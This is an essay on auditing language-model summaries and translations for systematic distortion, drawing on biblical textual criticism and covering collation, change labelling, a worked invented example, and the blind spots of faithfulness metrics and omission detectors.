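Someone who claims that a belief guided the changes should also count the places where the same belief would have led to a change but none occurred. In Mark 1:41, most manuscripts say that Jesus felt compassion for a leper who asked to be healed, but a few witnesses say that he became angry. Ehrman thinks that Mark wrote "angry" and that scribes changed it because it offended them, and Wallace is inclined to agree about the original wording. Yet Jesus is also angry in Mark 3:5, where nobody disputes the text. Ehrman's defenders could answer that anger at opponents is easier to accept than anger at a sick man. This is plausible, but it narrows the claim to one kind of anger, and far fewer passages can support it.

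Unchanged passages must be able to count against the theory. Gillis Gerleman noticed that the Greek translator of Job had kept some human descriptions of God and removed others. He dismissed the ones that remained as having "purely symbolical significance", according to *Anthropomorphisms in the Septuagint*. This reasoning would protect the theory from any evidence. Orlinsky's circle made the opposite mistake by accepting a tendency only if it held throughout a translated book. By that standard, even a tendency that held in 21 of 22 cases might not qualify. Translators can also be consistent about something narrow. In Leviticus, the Greek has "gift" every time the Hebrew speaks of God's "bread" or food, though other human descriptions of God remain.

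Changes in the opposite direction also matter. In Hosea 9:12 the Greek mentions God's flesh, a word that the Hebrew Bible never uses of God. One such case doesn't refute a tendency, but leaving such cases out of a collection can make any translator seem to have a single purpose. Ehrman responds that the New Testament changes he studied all favour the eventual winners. But, as he points out, the winners also did most of the later copying, so changes that favoured their opponents were less likely to survive. The agreement among the surviving changes is therefore weaker evidence of what scribes originally did.

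The scribe or translator may also have been working from a different text. Hixson's three scribes appeared to have habits that really came from the manuscript they were copying, and the Greek translators often worked from Hebrew manuscripts that differed from today's standard Hebrew text. In 1 Samuel 29:10, for instance, the Greek has a phrase about being good "before me" that the standard Hebrew lacks. Seleznev thinks it probably translates words from a lost Hebrew version. He left the phrase out of his table, then repeated the calculation with it included, and the probability rose only from three in a million to four in a million.

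Slips, harmonizations and idiomatic phrasing are common enough to consider before doctrine. But an explanation that fits each change separately may not fit all of them together. Taken alone, "before the Lord" in 1 Samuel 26:24 could reflect a translator's wish to avoid repeating a phrase. But that wish would not usually affect mainly references to God, and in the table God's eyes disappear in 21 of 22 cases, compared with 11 of 33 for human eyes. Similarly, if doctrinal variants were only misreadings, they ought to favor both sides of a controversy about equally, at least before the losing side's copies were lost.

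### Tendency and cause

If a pattern passes these tests, a tendency exists, but we still don't know who was responsible or why. Ehrman thinks it sensible to infer from Epp's figures that the scribe of Bezae, or the tradition behind him, was in some way anti-Jewish, though he notes that Epp did not draw this conclusion. If Barrett is right, the cause was a taste for emphasis, but readers of Bezae would still have met a harsher portrait of the Jews.

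The pattern may not come from one person's motives. Hyytiäinen (2019), in *Evolving Gamaliel Tradition in Codex Bezae Cantabrigiensis, Acts 5:38–39*, studied the speech in which the Jewish teacher Gamaliel advises leaving the apostles alone. He found intermediate stages between the short version in Vaticanus and the long one in Bezae, and concluded that the text had grown in layers, from several sources, with no sign of unified editing. The study covers only two verses, but if the rest of Acts grew the same way, a pattern in Bezae could be the work of many people who shared a prejudice, or who had different reasons for changes that happened to shift the text in the same direction.

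Even a clearly deliberate change may not reveal the belief behind it. In the Hebrew text of Exodus 25:8, God promises to dwell among the Israelites, but in the Greek he promises to appear among them. Fritsch's theory would suggest that the translator found dwelling somewhere too human for God. But being visible is hardly less human, and *Anthropomorphisms in the Septuagint* offers another motive, that Jews living far from Jerusalem may not have wanted a God confined to its Temple. In Genesis 6:7, the Greek replaces God's regret at having made humanity with anger, which is also a human emotion. Perhaps the translator disliked the idea that God could make a mistake. Theo van der Louw suggests that the translator connected the Hebrew verb with a similar one meaning "to be hot", which could have been deliberate wordplay.

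In *How Can You Know a Scribe's Intentions*, Ehrman accepts that scholars have only the finished copy and no access to the scribe's mind. When he writes that scribes changed a text "in order to" make it more orthodox, the phrase is shorthand for how the change functions. He still believes that scribes had motives and that scholars can make intelligent guesses about them. In *How Did Scribes Change Their Manuscripts*, he also concedes that a change that looks intentional may have been an accident.

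The regularity of a pattern sometimes suggests whether a translator followed it deliberately. The Targum of Samuel, an Aramaic translation, always renders "in the eyes of" literally when it refers to people and as "before" when it refers to God. Seleznev thinks translators may have applied such strict rules quite consciously. He describes the looser patterns in the Septuagint as "vague and half-conscious tendencies", which a translator could have followed without deciding to.

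## Comparing model outputs with the source, change by change

An auditor who has the source and the model's output can list every change between them. A fixed procedure is important because a reader who just looks for distortions will find the striking ones and overlook changes in the opposite direction. Textual scholars have automated such a procedure for manuscripts, and much of it also works for translations and summaries.

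### Collation by computer

The Gothenburg model, which grew out of a 2009 symposium, divides computer collation into five stages. As Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker explain in *Visualizing textual collation* (2024), they are:

1. Tokenization: the program divides each text into units, usually words.
2. Normalization: it makes a simplified copy of each unit, without differences that don't matter, such as capital letters.
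3. Alignment: it works out which units in the different texts correspond.
4. Analysis: a person or a program settles the doubtful cases, for instance by accepting near matches.
5. Visualization: the program outputs the result, often as a table.

Normalization can remove words that an auditor needs. Some text-processing tools discard very common words, which can include "may", "some" and "not".

Alignment is the hard part. Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker illustrate this with a sentence from *On the Origin of Species*. In 1859 Darwin wrote of "quite unknown, or dimly seen" laws, and in 1869 he changed it to "unknown, or but dimly understood". A program that compared the two phrases position by position would match only "dimly", because removing "quite" moves "unknown" and "or" one place to the left.

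An aligner looks instead for the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest number that turns the first *i* words of the source into the first *j* words of the version. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{omit source word } i\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{add version word } j\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij} & \text{pair the two words}\end{cases}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The program starts from $D(0,0)=0$ and fills in a table of these values, each from its neighbours. This is dynamic programming: solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. There are 1,683 ways to align Darwin's two phrases, but the table has only 36 cells. The last cell contains a 3, and tracing back the choices that led to it gives the three edits: omit "quite", add "but", and replace "seen" with "understood".

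This method always finds an optimal alignment of two texts. No known practical method does this for many texts at once. CollateX, a widely used collation program, aligns two versions and then adds the others one by one, so the result can depend on the order in which they are added. An auditor who has the source can avoid this problem by aligning each version with the source separately.

### From words to claims

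Word alignment suits light copyediting, where most of the wording survives. Even then, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In an essay that Abdulhai and colleagues gave to models, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A word aligner would record a few substitutions, even though they reverse the student's comparison.

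Word alignment is unreliable for summaries. A summary may share few words with its source, and many of those are words like "the" and "of", which recur so often that the aligner can easily pair the wrong ones. A summary may also merge two sentences into one. The method above also assumes that both texts keep the same order. If a summary opens with the source's last sentence, the aligner will report a long omission in one place and a long addition in another, although the sentence has only moved.

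The usual remedy is to align larger units by meaning. Vecalign, a program for matching texts with their translations, also uses dynamic programming, but it scores possible pairings by the similarity of their sentence embeddings and can link one sentence to several. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, tested four versions of this approach on 452 classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan. He joined each English translation into continuous text and measured how many of the human editors' pairings each system recovered. The best embedding system recovered 77%, while three procedures based on a language model recovered 93 to 94%.

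Part of the gap arose because the embedding systems could only link whole English sentences. In the *Therīgāthā*, a collection of verses by early Buddhist nuns, one English sentence often covers more than three lines of verse, and no choice of whole sentences could have recovered more than 10.8% of the pairings. Sentences are too large a unit for summaries as well. In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026), annotators linked the clauses of a text to summaries of it, and half of the sentences with summary-worthy information also contained clauses without it. A better unit is the single claim, usually about the length of a clause.

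Language models are now the best automatic aligners, but their output needs checking. When Metzger supplied long discourses with translators' notes, a single request to the model recovered only 71% of the pairings. Cutting the texts into short passages raised this to 93%, but he used the correct answers to decide where to cut. In the main test, 15 of the 452 single-request outputs failed a structural check, for example because the model had altered the English it was supposed to copy. An auditor can catch that error with a simple program that checks whether every quoted passage appears word for word in the text.

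Aligning summaries is harder, even for people. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) compared links between clauses and summaries in 16 kinds of English text. They scored the links with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of right links that are found. Two human annotators scored 0.70 against each other, and the best single model, Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, scored 0.60 against the human links. One typical error was to link a clause to a summary sentence that merely shared its topic. For example, GPT-5.6 linked a remark about borrowing "from your own people" to a summary sentence describing money as a form of debt.

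The annotators in both studies also recorded how each source clause was linked to the summary. A clause might match the summary directly, correspond to it approximately, or be one component of a more general statement. In a podcast that Ai and colleagues discuss, two speakers introduce themselves as a news editor and a managing editor, and the summary mentions "editors of Global Voices". An auditor who missed that link would count two omissions, when in fact the summary had merged the two titles. The models could not label these kinds of link reliably, so a person should check any claim that seems to be missing from the summary.

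Embeddings are useful for finding a claim's counterpart but poor at showing whether the claim has changed. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used a common embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with two other sentences. The contradiction, "Global warming is a hoax", had a similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with the original. Such changes are even harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with a copy saying that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. A person or a model therefore still has to read the claims after they are aligned.

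### Two labels for each change

Each change gets one label for the operation and another for its effect on meaning. The operations are the philologists' own: omission, addition, substitution and reordering. A workable set of effects is:

| Effect | What changes | Source | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | how firmly the text states a claim | the drug may help | the drug helps |
| Scope | how many cases, places or times a claim covers | some patients recovered | patients recovered |
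| Agency | who did something | police shot a man | a man died |
| Intensity | the strength of a feeling or quality | a disastrous year | a difficult year |
| Stance | the writer's approval or disapproval | the minister's feeble excuse | the minister's explanation |
| Attribution | whom the text credits with a claim | critics say the plan failed | the plan failed |

The labels for operation and effect are separate because the same operation can have different effects. For example, omitting "may" raises certainty, while omitting "some" widens scope. Different operations can also have the same effect, so an auditor who counted only omissions would miss cases where a model raises certainty by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

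The coder also notes the direction of the effect, or writes "no effect". An edit with two effects gets two rows. For example, changing "critics say the plan may have failed" to "the plan failed" removes the attribution and raises the certainty.

Omissions are the hardest changes to label. Automated detectors can flag a missing claim, but a coder has to decide how its absence affects the rest of the text. Omitting three failed trials matters, while omitting a street address rarely does. Even harmless omissions should stay in the table, because a tendency may appear only across many of them.

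Coders should not know which text is the source, since people who expect a model to exaggerate may see exaggeration that isn't there. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled the two texts only A and B, in random order, and asked 129 people which expressed more certainty. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One coder's view of a subtle change in certainty is therefore weak evidence, so an audit needs several coders for each change. For whole documents, Belem and colleagues added a step in which a language model matched each claim to its counterpart before comparing certainty. They tested the medical version of this step on 160 rewrites with known changes but have not yet validated it against human judgments.

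### A worked example

Suppose that a local newspaper publishes this invented report:

1. Norvell Water released untreated sewage into the River Tam on nine days last spring.
2. A university team reported that the spills may have killed trout in the upper river.
3. Residents were furious.
4. The company's apology came six weeks late and explained nothing.
5. The company has since replaced two of its five old pumps.

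An auditor asks three models to summarize it in no more than 50 words.

| Model | Summary |
|---|---|
| A | Untreated sewage entered the River Tam on nine days last spring. The spills may have killed trout in the upper river, a university team reported. Residents were concerned. Norvell Water apologized and has since replaced two of its five old pumps. |
| B | Norvell Water released untreated sewage into the River Tam on nine days last spring, killing trout. Residents were unhappy. The company apologized and has since replaced its old pumps. |
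| C | Norvell Water has replaced two of its five old pumps since it released untreated sewage into the River Tam on nine days last spring. A university team reported that the spills may have killed trout in the upper river. Residents were upset. The company apologized and is rebuilding trust. |

All three read well, and a quick check against the source might pass A entirely. The finished collation looks like this, with a dash where a model made no change:

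| Source | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Norvell Water released sewage | "sewage entered": substitution, agency removed | – | – |
| 2. A university team reported | moved to the end: reordering, no effect | left out: omission, attribution removed | – |
| 2. may have killed trout | – | "killing trout": substitution, certainty up | – |
| 2. in the upper river | – | left out: omission, scope wider | – |
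| 3. furious | "concerned": substitution, intensity down | "unhappy": substitution, intensity down | "upset": substitution, intensity down |
| 4. six weeks late and explained nothing | left out: omission, stance softer | left out: omission, stance softer | left out: omission, stance softer |
| 5. two of its five | – | left out: omission, scope wider | – |
| 5. the repair comes last | – | – | moved to the start: reordering, stance softer |
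| Not in the source | – | – | "is rebuilding trust": addition, stance softer |

Some of these labels are debatable. Opening with the new pumps makes the company look better, but another coder might call the reordering harmless. Model A's output does name Norvell in its last sentence, so a careful reader could work out whose sewage it was.

### What several models add

The row for "furious" shows why the effect label matters when comparing models. Each model's summary uses a different word, so a scholar looking for singular readings would count three. The effect label shows that all three models made the same change.

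Models often resemble one another in this way, agreeing in content while differing in wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions. They measured how far apart the answers were within one model, between models, and between random pairs of answers to any questions, and combined the three distances:

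$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

*N* is 1 when answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs. *N* was 0.91 when measured by embeddings, 0.34 for overlap in wording, and 0.12 for the stock phrases that open answers. The embedding figure probably exaggerates the agreement in content, since whole-answer embeddings matched people's judgments of meaning less well than sentence-by-sentence comparison did. These were answers to questions, and versions of a shared source would presumably overlap more in wording.

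In the example, only B stated a possible fish kill as fact. B might do this regularly, or it might have happened by chance, so the auditor requests 20 summaries from each model. If B states the deaths as fact in 17 of its summaries, A in one and C in two, chance is a poor explanation for B's behaviour. But this result covers only one sentence about trout. To show that B tends to raise certainty, the auditor has to repeat the test on many hedged claims and count what fraction of them B strengthens.

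van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, made checks of this sort on rewrites of personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 stories under three different instructions, and he measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the frequency of "I" and "my". Three separate rewrites of 50 stories gave similar measurements (the median reliability was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical results). Rewriting them at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 also left the pattern nearly unchanged. Belem and colleagues likewise found that distortions of certainty persisted at temperature zero, and in fact became more frequent.

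Some of the habits he found were specific to certain models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude split them, adding nine. Belem and colleagues saw similar differences between models when they rewrote scientific findings as news. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to use phrases like "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find".

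When van Nuenen asked the three models to improve the stories, each of the 13 features he measured moved in the same direction in all three. The average effect was more than twice as large in Gemini as in GPT-5.4. When several manuscripts share a change, philologists usually conclude that they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same change in the same place independently. Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker repeat the classicist James Willis's comparison that anyone who finds two shooting victims together in one house should not start by assuming there were two unconnected murderers.

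When several language models make the same change to a text, there are at least three possible causes. One is shared training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many models learn from overlapping collections of web text, with similar training objectives and fine-tuning. The task can also be the cause; for example, all three summaries of the Norvell report may have dropped the criticism of the apology to stay under 50 words. An ambiguous sentence in the source can also lead every model to the same mistake.

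An auditor can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the models still leave out the criticism when they have 80 words, the word limit was not the reason. To test whether the word "improve" had caused the changes, Van Nuenen asked the models only to "rewrite" the stories. The features moved in the same directions and by about as much, so the word was not the cause. The task itself still could be, because people might also make chatty stories more formal when rewriting them, and the study had no human rewriters. The source also mattered, since contractions such as "can't" fell sharply in transcribed speech but hardly at all in written recollections.

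### How an audit differs from the study of scribes

Access to the source removes the main weakness of singular readings, which is that they exclude mistakes other scribes also made. An auditor with the source can see every change a model made, even if many other models made the same one. If the source is exactly the text the model received, the auditor cannot mistake a peculiarity inherited from it for the model's own. The auditor can also generate more versions, at least until the provider replaces the model.

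A scribe's job was to reproduce the words, so almost every difference was a departure from the task, but the models weren't asked to copy the Norvell report. The collation therefore lists required changes, reasonable choices and distortions together, and separating them requires a human baseline. Even an apparently wrong alignment may be a legitimate choice. Metzger had three other language models review the cases where his aligners disagreed with the human editors, and they rated most of the disagreements defensible.

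### When the source is missing

Sometimes an auditor, like a philologist, has to work without the source, for example when a website has deleted an article but several machine-written versions remain. Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, tested how well one can estimate the source's position in embedding space from such versions.

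The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 100 short news items from randomly assembled headlines, using invented actors such as "the provisional council". They then tested three kinds of changes. In the first, they deleted a random sentence from the item. In the second, six models paraphrased it. In the third, three of those models rewrote it from a negative point of view and the other three from a positive one. The researchers converted all the texts into embeddings and calculated the mean and the median of the altered versions' embeddings. They then used cosine similarity to measure how close each came to the original's embedding, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

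| Estimate of the source | Deleted sentence | Paraphrase | Positive or negative slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the versions | 0.9977 | 0.9601 | 0.9763 |
| Median of the versions | 0.9988 | 0.9609 | 0.9801 |
| Closest single model | – | 0.9540 (Llama 3) | 0.9807 (Phi-4 mini) |
| Furthest single model | – | 0.8454 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.8699 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The median was closer to the source than nearly every individual model's version. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues also see support for the philologist Joseph Bédier, who preferred following one good manuscript to combining many, because Phi-4 mini's slanted versions were as close to the source as the median. But Llama 3 was closest for paraphrases, and nobody could have told from these versions which model to trust without having the sources.

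The method recovers a list of numbers but none of the wording. A high similarity is also less reassuring than it looks, because embeddings can change little when a sentence is negated. An auditor who had only the median could not tell whether the lost article said that the spills killed the trout or that they may have killed them.

The slanted versions were also an unusually favourable test, because half the models slanted the text one way and half the other. Suppose that *s* is the source's score on some attribute, *b* a bias that all the models share, $h_i$ the particular habit of model *i*, and $e_i$ its random error. The average of *n* versions is

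$$\bar v = s + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Averaging enough versions cancels the random errors, and may cancel each model's own biases if they differ in direction. The shared bias *b* remains no matter how many versions are averaged. Suppose a source scores 6 for anger. If three models add two points and three subtract two, the mean is 6. If all six subtract two, the mean and median are both 4.

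Shared biases of this kind occur. For instance, the model revisions that Abdulhai and colleagues studied fell in a region of embedding space that contained none of the human-written essays, and the average of the revisions would fall there too. Likewise, averaging "concerned", "unhappy" and "upset" will not produce "furious", and a reader with only the three Norvell summaries would not learn that the apology was late.

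An auditor could estimate *b* by running the same models on similar texts whose sources survive, and then subtract the estimate. If the models treat the lost text as they treat the others, this might roughly correct the score for anger, but it would not recover the detail about the six weeks.

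## What faithfulness checks catch and miss

Listing every change by hand is slow, so most evaluations rely on faster automatic checks. The common ones measure faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything the translation or summary states. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) uses *factuality* to mean agreement with what is known about the world. A summary that repeats a mistake from its source is faithful but not factual.

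Suppose that a source reads: "The drug may reduce symptoms in some older patients. One patient in ten became dizzy." Three versions each make one change:

- The first drops "may": "The drug reduces symptoms in some older patients."
- The second drops "some older": "The drug may reduce symptoms in patients."
- The third drops the sentence about dizziness.

Each change makes the drug look better.

### Entailment tests

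A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must accept the statement too. An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To test a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Falke and colleagues introduced this use in 2019 and found that classifiers trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries. FactCC, a 2020 classifier built to check summaries, gives each sentence a yes-or-no verdict. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) argues that such a verdict doesn't show degrees of error, so a slight overstatement and a complete invention can get the same result.

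A good classifier should flag the first version, since "may reduce" does not entail "reduces". The second is harder to judge, because the source entails "in patients" if it means "in at least some patients", but not if it means "in patients generally". The third version passes, because the source supports every word that remains.

Entailment tests are also biased in favor of summaries that weaken claims. A strong claim usually entails a weaker one, so a summary that changes "reduces" to "may reduce" will normally pass. In the opening example, summarizer A weakened five claims and strengthened five, while B strengthened all ten. Both made ten errors, but a perfect entailment test would find only five in A's summaries and all ten in B's. It would find none in the summaries of a third summarizer that weakened all ten claims.

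Researchers still use early test sets. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, includes 400 items from a 2019 collection and 1,250 from a 2020 one. For each item, the model reads a news article and a summary sentence and answers whether the article supports the sentence. A model could get all 1,650 right and still be unable to detect that a summary omits a side effect, because none of the items test for omissions.

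The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. Each model summarizes the same unpublished set of articles, and a detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations. This cutoff reduces the score to a yes or no, and a long, otherwise accurate summary with one missing "may" could easily stay above it.

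### Question-and-answer tests

Another family of tests, including FEQA (2020) and QAFactEval (2022), compares answers to questions. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks out phrases in the summary, mostly names and noun phrases.
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase answers.
3. A second model answers the same questions using only the source.
4. The program compares the two sets of answers and averages their similarity.

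For the first version of the drug report, one question might be "What does the drug reduce?" The answer from both texts is "symptoms", so the summary passes. The word "may" is not a noun phrase, and few questions would have it as their answer.

The second version might produce "In whom may the drug reduce symptoms?" The summary's answer is "patients" and the source's is "some older patients". A common way to compare them is F1, here calculated on shared words. All of the summary's answer appears in the source's, but only a third of the source's appears in the summary's, which gives

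$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times \tfrac13}{1+\tfrac13}=0.5$$

The test therefore registers a partial mismatch, though the average over many questions may bury it.

The third version produces no question about dizziness because the questions come from the summary. Generating them from the source would reveal the omission, since "What happened to one patient in ten?" has no answer in the third version. But a long source yields hundreds of questions whose answers don't belong in a good summary, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

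### Checking one claim at a time

A wrong claim is easy to miss in a summary that is mostly right, so many newer systems split summaries into single claims and check each against the source. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* combines 11 datasets in this format. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and an expert's label for whether the documents support the claim. In its 2024 results, a model with seven billion parameters outperformed much larger ones. A checker has to run once for every claim, so model size affects the cost. Running the benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

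The splitting can introduce errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital summaries discussed below, uses whole sentences partly because a model that breaks notes into facts can drop or alter details. If the splitter shortens a summary's "may reduce symptoms in some older patients" to "the drug reduces symptoms", the checker will mark an accurate summary as unfaithful.

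The results usually go into a support score:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{claims in the version that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the version}}$$

A faithful summary of the drug report makes two claims, both supported, and scores 2/2. A summary that omits the dizziness scores 1/1. Both scores are 100%, because an omitted claim is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Omitting difficult material can even raise the score if the model would have got some of it wrong.

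The opposite measure is coverage, the share of the source's important claims that appear in the version. The third version scores 1/2. Coverage is harder to automate because it requires a list of the important claims.

### Learned scores for translations

COMET, introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained to predict the scores that people give translations. It converts the source, the machine translation and a reference (a translation by a person) into embeddings, then outputs one number, usually between 0 and 1. Related models score translations without a reference, which is called quality estimation. A later model, xCOMET, also marks the passages it classifies as errors and rates their severity.

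In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested how much the translation metric COMET relies on the source and on the reference. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score was 0.890 with the correct inputs, 0.846 with the wrong source and 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source.

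If the human reference translation of the drug report had left out "may", COMET would probably favour a machine translation that left it out too.

Quality estimation avoids that problem but has its own gaps. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes an adversarial test in which a strong quality estimation model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. Omissions are also hard to detect. HalOmi is a set of translations in 18 language directions that people labelled for omissions and invented content. In *M²PO* (2025), one leading reference-free model scored 11.6 points lower on this set when the test included partial omissions than when the errors were more blatant, and xCOMET scored 10.8 points lower.

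In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,031 translations and compared the metrics' scores before and after. COMET, xCOMET and a similar metric, MetricX-24, responded adequately when a sentence lost its subject or object. None of the metrics tested reliably detected a wrong tense, or a wrong title such as "king" for "duke". The researchers standardized the score drops within each metric, so a poor result may only mean that the metric penalized that error less than others. Even so, an auditor who used low scores to look for distortion would find some kinds much more easily than others.

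### Expert error annotation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a system for recording errors in a translation. A trained annotator compares the translation with its source, marks each faulty passage, and records the error's type, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. The score starts at zero, and each error subtracts points (WMT, 2025). A common weighting subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

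An attentive annotator could catch all three changes to the drug report in a translation. They would probably mark the missing "may" as a mistranslation, and the missing "some older" and the missing side effect as omissions. This kind of checking works less well for summaries, because a summary is supposed to omit things.

For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) had annotators mark the errors and then rate each passage from 0 to 100. It used their ratings to judge automatic metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces the standings. The figures below average two measures of agreement with the human ratings, one for single passages and one for whole translation systems.

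| Metric | Method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general language model, no reference | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general language model, no reference | 0.828 |
| chrF | counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | learned score | 0.736 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned score with error marking | 0.681 |

General language models have quickly overtaken older reference-based metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reported that the older metrics still beat them on single passages in the previous year's competition. The Hunyuan team's own evaluator, TransRubric, uses a language model to label errors much as an MQM annotator would. It scored 0.832, barely above the same model without the error labels. The labels are mainly useful because an auditor can consult them to see what went wrong.

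Based on how each method works, the checks should behave roughly as follows on the drug report, though any particular system may do better or worse.

| Check | "may" dropped | "some older" dropped | Dizziness dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | flagged | depends on what "in patients" means | missed |
| Questions written from the version | usually missed | partial mismatch | missed |
| Questions written from the source | usually missed | partial mismatch | flagged |
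| Claim by claim | flagged | depends on what "in patients" means | missed |
| COMET | perhaps a lower score, with no reason given | perhaps a lower score, with no reason given | probably a lower score, with no reason given |
| MQM annotation | mistranslation | omission | omission |

### Detecting omissions

Omissions are a significant problem. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts and found 46 omissions but only five hallucinations. Two detectors from November 2026 approach the problem differently.

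Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, alter one fact in the source and measure whether the summary becomes less probable. Let *X* be the source and *S* a summary of *T* tokens. A language model computes the average log-probability of the summary's tokens:

$$\ell(S\mid X)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid X,s_{<t})$$

The researchers then replace one fact to make an altered source, *X′*, and run the calculation again on the same summary. The difference is

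$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X')$$

Suppose the altered drug report has "became nauseous" instead of "became dizzy". A summary that mentions dizziness no longer fits the report, so its probability drops and Δ is large. A summary that never mentioned dizziness fits about as well as before, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

The test used 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary with the omission than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaging over up to three replacement facts gave 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, compared with 0.640 for the best alternative, an entailment classifier.

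They also ran several controls, using a single change to the source each time:

| Change to the source | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the chosen fact | 0.713–0.779 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different item | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete the chosen fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the chosen fact, then subtract the effect of a paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

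The method responds to the right part of the source, since unrelated changes give results close to guessing. Deleting the fact works as well as inventing an alternative. But the last row shows a serious problem. A summary that copied the word "dizzy" becomes less probable when the source changes to "light-headed", although the meaning is nearly the same. Once the researchers subtracted this effect, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Four pairs had no usable paraphrase, so that row covers only 76. The method partly measures shared wording, and would probably do worst on summaries that paraphrase heavily.

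An automatic check found faults in the construction of 12 of the 80 test pairs, though excluding them barely changed the main results. The method still requires someone to choose which facts to test, but it shows some promise for qualifications such as "may" and "some older". On the 24 pairs that tested these, one of the models reached 0.766 with a single replacement.

OmitEHR makes that choice automatically, by learning what clinicians include. Lin and colleagues collected 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its notes and a clinician-written summary. GPT-5-mini labelled all 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the summary stated their content directly, reflected it indirectly or omitted it. The researchers then trained a smaller model on most of the admissions to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would cover. To check a new machine-written summary, this model picks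 the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. The detector reports any that are missing.

Two doctors reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 machine-written summaries, along with ten from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced each suggestion.

| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
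|---|---|---|
| Suggestions confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Suggestions confirmed by both | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR did better on every measure, but the doctors agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed. They also saw a short machine-written explanation with each suggestion, which may have influenced them. The researchers included no sentences known to be unimportant, which would have helped measure how readily the doctors accepted suggestions. The study also doesn't show how many omissions the detector missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per admission.

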